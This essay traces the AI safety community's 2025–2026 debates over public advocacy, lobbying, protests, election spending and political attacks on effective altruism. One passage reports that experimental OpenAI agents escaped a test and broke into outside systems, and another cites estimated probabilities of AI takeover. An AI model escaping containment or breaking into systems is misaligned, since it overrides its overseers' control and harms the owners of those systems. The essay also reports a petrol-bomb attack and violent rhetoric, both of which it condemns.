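Someone else wanted to go further than Soares and denounce people in AI companies as evil, so that they would be ostracized until they left and spoke out. Others objected that a person can do something terrible without being evil, and that the label makes it harder for them to change course gradually. Soares hadn't asked for any of this, but within a few comments of his plea for frankness about a danger, people were arguing about punishment. Scott Alexander had feared roughly this when he defended friendship with the companies in 2022.

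### The book goes on sale

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared on 16 September 2025 and reached the New York Times best-seller lists. In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual, while the New Yorker and the Guardian put it on their lists of the year's best books. The New York Times also ran a profile of Yudkowsky, which the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged fair and mostly accurate in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*.

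Marche's comparison was the kind of ridicule that opponents of publicity had predicted since the argument over MIRI's leaflet. But his was one opinion among several, and serious newspapers still covered the book. Its sales show that a very blunt claim could find a large audience, though they don't show how many readers it convinced.

Many people who already feared AI thought the book's title claimed too much. One commenter had preordered the book but doubted that its title was true. Another preferred to say that the threat was real and that society should do more about it. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, contrasted MIRI with the "incrementalists", who prefer a moderate tone. He noted that each camp sincerely believed its own message and also, "coincidentally", considered it the better publicity. That is a reason to discount either camp's claims about its own effectiveness.

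### Counting researchers and advocates

The Center for AI Policy, in Washington, had already tried speaking frankly to Congress. It called for government licensing of powerful AI, independent auditors and emergency powers. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years, and three offices accepted its changes to draft bills. It ran out of money and closed in 2025.

A former employee blamed both the Center and its funders. The Center had hired too fast and put people in unsuitable jobs, and two founding members had left early. Funders demanded more of advocates than of researchers, because poor advocacy can do harm while poor research usually just wastes money. The employee at first assumed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but after talking to people who knew the funding world, decided that this was too strong and that the Center's own mistakes had mattered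 more.

Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, thought the whole field had its priorities wrong and tried to measure the imbalance. He searched organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles for people working on AI governance in the United States. He classed fellows and policy analysts as researchers, classed government relations and communications staff as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two. He left out government employees, most professors and everyone doing technical work on alignment. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1.

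He had an interest in the result, since most of the field's institutional funders had turned down his own advocacy group. He relied on snap judgements about whom to include, and he offered to show his list only to people he trusted not to circulate it. He also left out the Center's ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would have made the ratio of researchers to advocates about 3.1 to 1. But he also lowered the ratio by excluding British researchers, including 32 at GovAI, although much of their work was relevant to American policy. When he allowed for the time researchers spend talking to officials, the ratio was still nearly 3 to 1. The two groups would be equal only if he had overlooked almost 150 advocates, so the imbalance was very probably real.

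It was not necessarily a mistake. Green-Lowe compared the field to a building site, where one surveyor can greatly help a thousand carpenters but five surveyors can do little for one carpenter. The comparison assumes that the builders know what to build, and many people in AI governance thought the field did not. His figure is also a poor measure of the outside game, because many of the advocates he counted were there to talk to Congress, and a group could double their number without addressing any voters.

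He kept the list private because some organisations that worried about catastrophe took care to look like ordinary think tanks, and others feared attacks from politicians such as Cruz. Many insiders had built their careers around being the people officials would call in an AI emergency. Green-Lowe thought the disguise was self-defeating, because an official who believed it would have no reason to call them, and one who saw through it would have no reason to trust them.

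### Parliamentarians, a prohibition and hunger strikes

In Britain, ControlAI had more success with frank briefings. Between late 2024 and May 2025 its staff briefed more than 70 members of the Westminster Parliament and the devolved legislatures. By December more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its campaign, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The statement they supported mentioned extinction and said superintelligence would endanger national security, but it asked only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the government had already promised.

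ControlAI combined the frankness Soares wanted with a request his friend might have approved of. The campaign is better evidence for candour than the book's endorsements, because its signatories were serving politicians who went on the record. They gave up little by signing, however, and the government introduced no such law in 2025. ControlAI also tried to reach a wider audience through people who make online videos. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public".

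On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, who had also signed the one-sentence statement of 2023; Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

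The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one. The institute had given up the companies' support and gained signatories from both ends of American politics. It had also made public consent a condition, which few people in either community had proposed when they were debating whether to warn the public at all.

Meanwhile a handful of activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's offices, and Michael Trazzi outside Google DeepMind's. Climate activists have usually fasted to pressure governments, according to Transformer, but these strikers addressed the companies directly. Trazzi demanded only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing more powerful models if the other leading companies did too. Neither company gave way. The strikes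 did attract reporters, which PauseAI's small demonstrations had often failed to do. Holly Elmore said those demonstrations were small because people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting".

### Leicht's case against building a movement

On 3 September 2025, between Soares's post and the book, the policy writer Anton Leicht published *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He urged funders and organisations to keep away from building a popular movement, arguing that it would do more harm than good even by the standards of people who fear extinction.

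He expected people with other causes to take over the movement. Most people who want AI regulated are worried about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and few have followed the arguments about losing control of AI. A movement would need these people, so it would have to make very simple claims, and he cited the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as an early sign of this. Its members would then push it towards their own concerns, and politicians could satisfy them with laws that regulated AI without reducing the risk of extinction.

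He thought AI safety was especially vulnerable because its requests keep changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would have been demanding something unworkable by 2025. Experts can quickly drop an outdated request, but activists may feel betrayed by the change. A movement also can't easily tell whether it is winning, because nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits.

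Leicht also feared that an organised movement would undermine the public support that already existed. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He believed senators did so because the opposition, voiced in part by Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, looked like genuine public feeling. If donors worried about extinction had organised it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as artificial. A few thousand activists matter to a politician mainly as evidence of what many other voters think, and they are much weaker evidence if somebody has recruited them.

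The last objection was guilt by association. Few people know much about AI safety, so a protest that goes wrong may be the first they hear of it. Opponents will blame researchers and policy advisers for it, especially if the same donors fund them and the protesters. Leicht preferred narrow groups with their own reasons to care about AI. His model was Encode, a youth organisation that had worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Unions and artists could campaign in the same way on jobs and copyright.

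*Should AI safety be a mass movement?*, a forum post that also favoured persuading officials, adds that governments handle some of the gravest risks, such as asteroids and biological weapons, without voters demanding it. The comparison is not very reassuring, because no large industry makes money from asteroids as one does from AI.

Leicht's argument about changing requests is strongest against technical requests. He observed that Britain's campaign to leave the European Union held together because it had a single ambitious goal, and that AI safety had no such goal. Seven weeks later, the October statement supplied one. "Do not build superintelligence" doesn't go out of date when companies find a new way of training models. But many people in AI safety don't want a prohibition, so he was right that the field had no common goal.

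PauseAI's experience with the artists also suggests that capture may be less likely than he thought. He expected people with other grievances to join in large numbers and take over, but PauseAI couldn't get the artists to join. A larger, better-funded movement might still be captured.

When a reader accused him of wanting to keep the public out, Leicht replied that he welcomed people who became involved of their own accord but objected to strategists building that involvement. That distinction is hard to apply, because somebody has to organise any campaign. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, was encouraged by how quickly the British campaign against the slave trade changed public opinion. A small committee started that campaign in 1787. Parliament took twenty years to ban the trade, and slavery itself lasted about three decades more, which would alarm anyone who expects superintelligence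 within a few years.

### Lessons from other movements

Earlier in the year, Social Change Lab had taken a more favourable view of a mass movement. In *AI is on the march*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) found that most AI advocacy was expert-driven, slow and "disconnected from broader public energy". They thought social movements might be particularly well suited to a technology that changes fast and unpredictably. Their work is relevant to both of Leicht's main fears, though they weren't responding to him.

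On capture, Cathy Rogers told Transformer that climate campaigners benefit from their variety. Some try to change how everyone thinks, while others buy shares in energy companies or help green candidates. She said this works because they share one goal, to slow and reverse global warming. She wondered whether people worried about copyright, jobs and extinction could ever agree on a shared goal, and suggested that they might if they met regularly. Her answer to Leicht therefore depends on an agreement that nobody had yet reached. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expected an alliance to fill up with passionate people who misunderstood the problem, and gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

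Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025) lists five things a movement needs: a shared grievance, an event that prompts people to act, leaders with a story to tell, money, and a political opening. It says that AI has produced only scattered protests and that most people are "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it". One of its examples of successful protest is wrong, because it credits the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in 2020 with forcing San Francisco to ban facial recognition, which the city had already done in 2019.

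Experiments have tested guilt by association, though for other causes. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, the researchers varied the aims and tactics of an animal rights group that participants read about. The group wanted either to improve farms or to end all use of animals. Its members either marched peacefully, or blocked traffic, threw blood over delivery lorries and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

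Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them but raised the moderate group's average rating from 5.01 to 5.25. An experiment on climate groups found a similar effect, as support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a different scale. The moderates looked less extreme by comparison. The effects are small, and the researchers warned that showing people the two groups one after the other may have encouraged this comparison.

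Radical aims did not have this effect on support. Elmore had hoped that demanding a pause would make licensing look moderate, and MIRI makes a very radical demand while behaving conventionally. These experiments give little reason to expect that making such a demand politely will win support for more moderate groups. But they measured attitudes to organisations, so a radical demand could still make a milder policy seem more reasonable.

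Social Change Lab looked for the effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil, a group that opposes new oil and gas projects, spent a week disrupting the motorway around London. Social Change Lab worked with the polling company YouGov to question 1,415 British adults before and after the protests. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Overall support for the moderate group rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, though a United Nations climate summit held at the same time may explain some of the rise. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with more support for climate policies, and there were signs that it hardened sceptics against them.

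Other researchers have reported less favorable results. In two studies that Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes, disruptive protest put people off the activists without reducing support for the wider movement. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a worse result, in which support fell for both the activists and climate policies, and moderates gained nothing. Across these studies, disruption generally made the people responsible for it unpopular, but the findings differ on whether anyone else benefits.

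Leicht knew of this research and accepted that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly separate, but he doubted that the public would see AI groups that way. Simpson and colleagues had also warned that opponents might deliberately tie moderates to radicals and cancel the benefit. Climate campaigners have had decades to establish separate names, and nearly everyone in Britain had heard of Just Stop Oil, but few people could have named two AI safety organisations.

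An incident that November showed how quickly the problem could arise. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat allegedly made by an activist whom reports described as a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI openly favours civil disobedience, but UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes its website as praising "non-violent movements". The group condemned violence after the lockdown, as did PauseAI, a separate organisation that forbids its members to do anything illegal.

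## 2026: public alarm, election money and political attacks on effective altruism

In a survey for the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, leaders in AI safety ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a forum post from that summer, reports the result and criticizes the field for doing little about it. In 2017, most people working on AI safety had told Freitas-Groff that only research was useful for the time being. Prioritizing advocacy did not necessarily mean addressing the public, because advocacy can also include private meetings with ministers.

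Some people were already looking for allies among elected politicians. That same month, Yudkowsky and Soares hosted Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing critic of billionaires, at MIRI's offices in Berkeley, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Few "normies", meaning people outside the subculture, had joined the movement.

### A small protest and an attack

In March, Michaël Trazzi, who had fasted outside Google DeepMind the year before, organised a rally called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, mostly men and nearly all white. Soares and Holly Elmore spoke. Few passers-by would have understood one sign, which demanded a pause from anyone who wasn't "consistently candid", the phrase OpenAI's board had used when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

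In the early hours of 10 April, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI. Over about two years, he had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord chat server under the name "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*.

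PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and others in AI safety quickly condemned it too. Many people outside the field were less shocked. Some cheered on Reddit and Instagram, and one asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail.

The field was already nervous about such language. The Center for AI Safety had hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement, and parted with him a little over two weeks later over recordings in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down.

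The suspect's messages show that he had spent time among people who feared AI, but not that anyone there encouraged him. A group with an open chat room can't choose who joins. Transformer argued for more organising, because decades of climate campaigning had produced little violence against oil executives and politics gives angry people an alternative to violence. That is plausible as a general rule, but this suspect had already found a peaceful organisation, and if the charges are true, it did not restrain him.

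Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, wanted the safety community to join people angry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy expected Congress to legislate on AI anyway, and thought the groups that organised would decide what the law contained. Anton Leicht had warned against such an alliance the year before, because he thought the allies would take it over.

### Two arguments from one French organisation

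The post on political will was by a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) who had moved from technical research to policy two years earlier. Its central claim was that governments and companies were not using safety measures that experts already understood. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder to build a biological weapon with AI's help. People had recommended screening for years, and the American government's AI plan mentioned it, but no law required it.

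To show how much political will might matter, the co-founder cited the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had compared two scenarios. In the first, which is roughly like the present, perhaps ten people inside each AI company try to put safety measures in place. In the second, governments slow AI down under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt tentatively put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent in the first scenario and 7 per cent in the second, though he later estimated a smaller difference. These are one researcher's guesses, but they explain why someone might favour more advocacy over more research.

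According to the post, most powerful officials had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. The co-founder counted 40 members of the US Congress, about 7 per cent, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, and roughly three who would push for safety even if it meant some personal sacrifice. CeSIA also searched the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI. The word "cyber" appeared in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. Some submissions may have described a catastrophe in other words, but probably not enough to close that gap.

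The co-founder blamed self-censorship for part of this and gave an example. About ten organisations drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, but the final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The organisations feared that officials would stop reading if they reached a risk they disagreed with. CeSIA argued for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own text. It had also removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which the co-founder now regretted. This is one participant's account, but it shows that the old reticence still affected what organisations published in 2026.

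The proposed remedy was still mostly to persuade officials directly. The co-founder thought it also mattered to raise public concern so that officials would find it harder not to act, but wrote about persuading them. The intended audience was the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers and the people around them. The co-founder argued that one meeting would not persuade them, so funders should stop rejecting projects just because someone else had already spoken to the same ministry.

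The same co-founder also defended policy work that the public never sees, including private memos and letters written for a single policymaker, and estimated that it made up 70 per cent of CeSIA's work. Newcomers tend to deliver an urgent message regardless of what the official needs, a style the co-founder called "the bazooka". The alternative was to help with whatever the official was working on that month and to raise the greater danger after gaining the official's trust. A British campaign can recover from some bad meetings because Parliament has hundreds of members, but in France perhaps two or three people in the executive matter for AI policy, and they all know one another.

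These two arguments are in tension. The first is a complaint that organisations hide what worries them most, while the second is advice to wait before mentioning it. The co-founder answered that an adviser must eventually explain the risks or become a sycophant, but that does not settle how long to wait. The Washington fellows of 2023 had the same difficulty.

A critic who worked in the same French circles objected more sharply that outsiders cannot criticise work they cannot see, so a clumsy organisation can ruin relations with the few officials who matter and never learn that it did. The critic wanted advisers to explain openly what they believed and why, not for them to do less inside work. The co-founder also accepted a colleague's point that public pressure may have helped insiders get some of their access, and admitted that a change of government can end it.

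### Whether to leave the companies

On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped from a test and broken into outside systems. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, puts the number of agents at more than 1,200. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The incident helped the campaigners, who could now point to something that had happened.

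In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and warned in a post that AI could cause human extinction. He left two months before he would have received his shares. More than 100 million people reportedly read the post within a day, far more than MIRI had reached with its book or the Center for AI Safety with its meetings.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel at first took the story at face value. But in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he argued that Coxon had feared AI and belonged to an organised group of like-minded people before he joined either company, and that the group had helped him choose when to speak out. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fear seemed sincere. If Goertzel was right about the history, readers who thought an ordinary programmer had suddenly become afraid of his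 own work were misled about him. That would not mean they were misled about AI, since Coxon had still seen both companies from the inside and given up money to say what he thought.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio went further, in an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Effective altruists had spent a decade helping safety-minded people get jobs at those companies, a strategy that relied on the access Bengio was asking people to give up. Scott Alexander had argued in 2022 that the movement would lose a great deal by turning against the companies.

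An episode at OpenAI that autumn suggests what such people can do if they stay. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give a second $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposed most AI regulation. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that he withdrew the gift, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. If everyone who objected had already resigned, Brockman would have faced less resistance. But Coxon's resignation drew more public attention than any internal complaint could have, so whether an employee should stay or resign probably depends on whether they have more influence over their colleagues or the public.

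### Officials turn on effective altruism

In mid-September the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the department's head, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military, and his under secretary Emil Michael called its ideology "dangerous". Nolan and Forlini explain that the administration wanted to prevent AI regulation, which it feared would help China and hurt a stock market that depended on AI companies. The week before they wrote, Altman and Amodei had warned loudly about AI, and Trump had quickly rejected an international slowdown. Attacking effective altruism was a way to discredit worries about AI without arguing about AI itself.

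The movement was easy to caricature because its members are mostly young, male, white and left-leaning, and many work at the companies they want to restrain. Nolan and Forlini report that some people feared the attacks would break up an emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules, although public concern about AI seemed to grow after the attacks began.

At the end of October, Wang alleged in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, that effective altruists were making a "premeditated effort" to win public support for government action to slow AI. Much of the evidence concerned *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company employees about slowing AI, which two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, had supported. Wang showed that one of Guidelight's leaders had joined the EA Forum in 2015, spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and worked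 for a charity that received money from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. Another Guidelight leader had donated to a political committee supported mainly by a group that Anthropic funded. Encode shared donors with the effective altruism movement.

These links show that the letter's supporters moved in the same circles, which the two communities have never denied, but not that anyone planned the political aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in in advance, or that the employees signed for any reason other than agreement. The letter itself named both non-profits. Organising a letter after an alarming event is ordinary campaigning, and the word "premeditated" gives Wang's charge its force.

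But the article also shows a drawback of the old preference for working through private contacts. Readers who know effective altruism mainly through its donors, fellowships and friendships will naturally look for hidden coordination, as Politico's readers did in 2023. Leicht had predicted this reaction and concluded that strategists should not organise a movement. One could as easily conclude that they should have organised one earlier and in the open, with more members unconnected to the donors.

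Some effective altruists had a different complaint. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) objected that a movement that had helped save some 340,000 lives, mostly young children's, had become known for saying AI would kill everyone. Olvera, a former diplomat, thought that only one wing of AI safety put the chance of extinction above 50%, that officials and reporters treated that wing as typical, and that the rest of the field was too quiet. After many conversations, Olvera also suspected that some of the loudest people privately thought extinction was less likely and expressed certainty to spur others into action.

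In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour had accused moderates of publicly understating their fears, whereas Olvera accused alarmists of overstating theirs. Both accusations rest mainly on private conversations that nobody else can check, and both could be true of different people.

### Did AI become a party issue?

Opponents of publicity had long feared that AI safety would become one party's cause. Elmore had imagined Trump adopting it, but by October 2026 Trump's officials were mocking people who called AI an existential threat. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to ban superintelligence and called AI "the existential crisis of our time".

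Some strategists welcomed the division. Shaunna Thomas, who ran the new political group Guardrails Alliance, said that Republican leaders stood against most Americans on AI, and she wanted Democrats to exploit this boldly. One of the group's senior advisers, who had managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, called AI safety a fight against corporate power in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) and recommended the populist left's methods for winning it. The adviser argued that any rule strong enough to reduce the risk of extinction would also reduce AI companies' profits, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could be an ally when it mattered.

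That is a good reason to expect the companies to resist, but a weaker reason to adopt the language of the left, because Republicans can also distrust large companies and a safety law needs to survive changes of government. Humans in Control, a grassroots group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, instead described itself as cross-partisan and hoped to make AI safeguards a serious issue in the 2028 election. Its long-term goal was an externally verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

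The division was much less complete below the level of party leaders. Lieu had found a Republican partner for his bill, and another Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced a revised bill on advanced AI the same day. Safety-minded donors gave to candidates of both parties. The administration's actions were less consistent than its slogans. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that a new government body called the Super Intelligence Force met in October and commissioned a report on AI risks, including the risk of losing control of models. It asked Emil Michael, who had been one of the officials attacking effective altruists a month earlier, to set up a system for reporting incidents.

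The old fear was partly right, since the leaders of one party did turn against the movement. It is much less clear whether public warnings caused this. The administration opposed regulation for economic and strategic reasons, and would have had the same reasons to attack a quiet lobby that came close to winning. Hegseth's complaint, for example, was about pressure on the military and had little to do with frightening the public. Publicity did make effective altruists a more useful target, because officials would not bother to discredit them unless voters had heard their warnings.

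### How safety donors became election funders

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Brockman. Its backers hoped to discourage politicians from regulating AI, much as the cryptocurrency industry had used money to influence candidates in 2024.

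This threat brought in donors on the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi he began giving after watching Leading the Future raise money. He did not want fear of punishment by a "deep-pocketed and ruthless" group to keep politicians quiet about AI. Other donors gave the same motive and said it mattered more to them than party loyalty or a particular policy.

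By mid-October, safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the election, according to figures that Curi obtained. Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million, much of it from people who worked in technology. Another new committee, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backed, gave a further $3 million to support Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and was now running for Congress.

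Leading the Future and its affiliates had spent only $28.4 million. Hashim and Irwin report that the committee received no new donations in the third quarter and that Conway regretted donating to it. It had spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who favoured AI regulation. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The committee even spent $200,000 supporting Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act.

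Hashim and Irwin blame Leading the Future for misjudging voters, who wanted regulation, and for underestimating how many employees of AI companies would pay to oppose the committee. They write for a publication whose reporting reportedly helped provoke the revolt at OpenAI, so they have a stake in the story, but the spending figures come from public filings. Leading the Future replied that a law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and that anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. It had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans.

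It is hard to say how much of this was a contest between the AI industry and its critics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the companies and executives that had given more than $180 million to groups connected with the industry. Hashim and Irwin count Public First, which Anthropic funded, as a safety group. Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic wanted more regulation than Leading the Future did and also had a commercial interest in what the regulation required.

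The $48 million did not amount to a popular movement, since a few donors can pay for advertisements without persuading anyone to attend a meeting. The spending was an outside game because it tried to influence voters, but it relied on money, which effective altruists already had, and needed few new members. It also carried the risks of ordinary politics. Some Democrats complained that Guardrails Alliance was opposing members of their party and might help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate AI.

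### The November results

On 3 November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger about data centres helped decide several important races, and that committees favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, found that the committees lost their largest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and that most of the Republicans they backed also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

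The day after the vote, the technology critic Molly White counted the competitive races that the AI and cryptocurrency committees had entered. News organisations had called twelve of them, and the committees' side had lost nine. White calculated in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that the committees had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The industries could still claim many victories, but White wrote the following week, in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), that these were mostly in seats their candidates were always going to win.

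The results show that industry money could not protect its favoured candidates in a bad year, but they are much weaker evidence about voters' views on AI safety. The Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, including ones in Kansas and South Carolina. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman 2026) described the night chiefly as a rejection of Trump and his party. A committee that backed Republicans in close races was going to lose most of them whatever its position on AI. White's totals also include cryptocurrency money, and a voter who objects to a data centre next to a school may never have thought about extinction.

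Before the election, Thomas had proposed a stricter test. Candidates who took the industry's money and opposed real regulation had to lose, and people had to see the money as a central reason for their defeat. Such candidates often lost. It is difficult to establish that people saw the money as a central reason, because the president's unpopularity dominated the election, but politicians act on their beliefs about why candidates lost as well as on the actual causes. If enough members of Congress concluded that AI money was a liability, the safety donors would have got much of what they paid for.

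### Asking everyone to speak

On 25 November Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which had long steered people into research and government, published *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), a list of things people could do about AI without changing jobs. The first was to tell friends, relatives and colleagues candidly about their fears. The second was to speak out repeatedly on social media, and the third was to write to, phone and visit their elected representatives.

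Wiblin thought that large majorities in several countries already wanted companies to develop AI more carefully, but gave the issue too little weight compared with others. He argued that if voters made AI one of their top few concerns, the American government could stop a race to superintelligence without much difficulty, because only a few thousand experts know how to build it and the necessary chips come from a handful of factories. China might then agree to a treaty, and if it refused, the United States could offer concessions, apply pressure or, as a last resort, sabotage Chinese projects.

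Yudkowsky considered the same kind of strategy in 2008 and rejected it as too slow and uncertain. Wiblin was more hopeful, mainly because public opinion had begun to shift quickly and further accidents would probably shift it again. His argument is more persuasive about America than about China, where sabotage could start the conflict that a treaty is meant to prevent.

He also abandoned much of the old caution about fidelity. He suggested sending videos to worried friends, which leaves the explanation to experts, but otherwise trusted readers to know what would interest the people around them. He thought insiders could not do this work for readers, because there were too few insiders and politicians needed to hear what ordinary people believed.

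Katja Grace, who had argued for slowing AI in 2022, proposed organising such people into a group called Firebell. Members would endorse a short statement that AI was a dire threat and an emergency, and then "make noise". They might raise the subject at family dinners, write to politicians or ring bells across a city at eight every evening. Grace's *Memo* (2026) explains that a single simple statement would limit how much the message changed as it spread. Elmore had chosen the word "pause" for a similar reason.

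The groups that already did this work had very little money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argued that funders had badly neglected them, that the chance to slow AI might be short, and that they needed money within weeks. The post was partly an appeal for funds, since Gates had run one such group and the organisations wrote most of their own descriptions. But the sums support the complaint. PauseAI had raised about $600,000 since 2023 and used it to build a presence in more than 15 countries, while safety donors spent eighty times as much on a single American election.

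PauseAI argued for more public campaigning because existing experts could write policies but could not give politicians a reason to adopt them. At a conference the group held at the European Parliament, a member of the Parliament told the organisers that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. Her remark shows why Freitas-Groff's correspondents were wrong to assume that a campaign could wait until the policies were ready, though one politician's view is not enough to show that public support would change many votes.

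### Outside Anthropic's door

On 19 November, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, police arrested demonstrators at its San Francisco headquarters (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike there. He wanted the company to stop recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and each version becomes better at making the next. Earlier that month Anthropic had said in a securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

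Callender listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast. Some were drastic, such as a treaty to halt AI development, or a decision by Anthropic to stop its research and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue lobbying for such a treaty. Others concerned his health and whether he had found a better use for his time. Anthropic could easily have met one condition, which was to put a warning to customers on its products, headed "AI might kill everyone". TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) points out that the company had already told investors something similar in its prospectus.

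*A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that a second protester joined Callender for a planned four-day fast, and that on Thanksgiving several others sat with him around a table of empty plates. Callender reached the tenth day of his fast on 2 December. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) observed that for a movement about the apocalypse, AI safety advocates were strikingly hesitant about drastic measures. Some of that hesitation comes from fear of violence or of looking foolish, and some comes from disagreement about how large the danger is, since people who put it at a few per cent have less reason to fast.

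Connor Williams offered another explanation on the day of Anthropic's share sale. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and called for "humanists" to take the lead. Critics had made a version of the first charge in 2017, when Open Philanthropy bought a seat on OpenAI's board. METR's Daniel Filan had also said in a 2024 survey that if people worried about the climate had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

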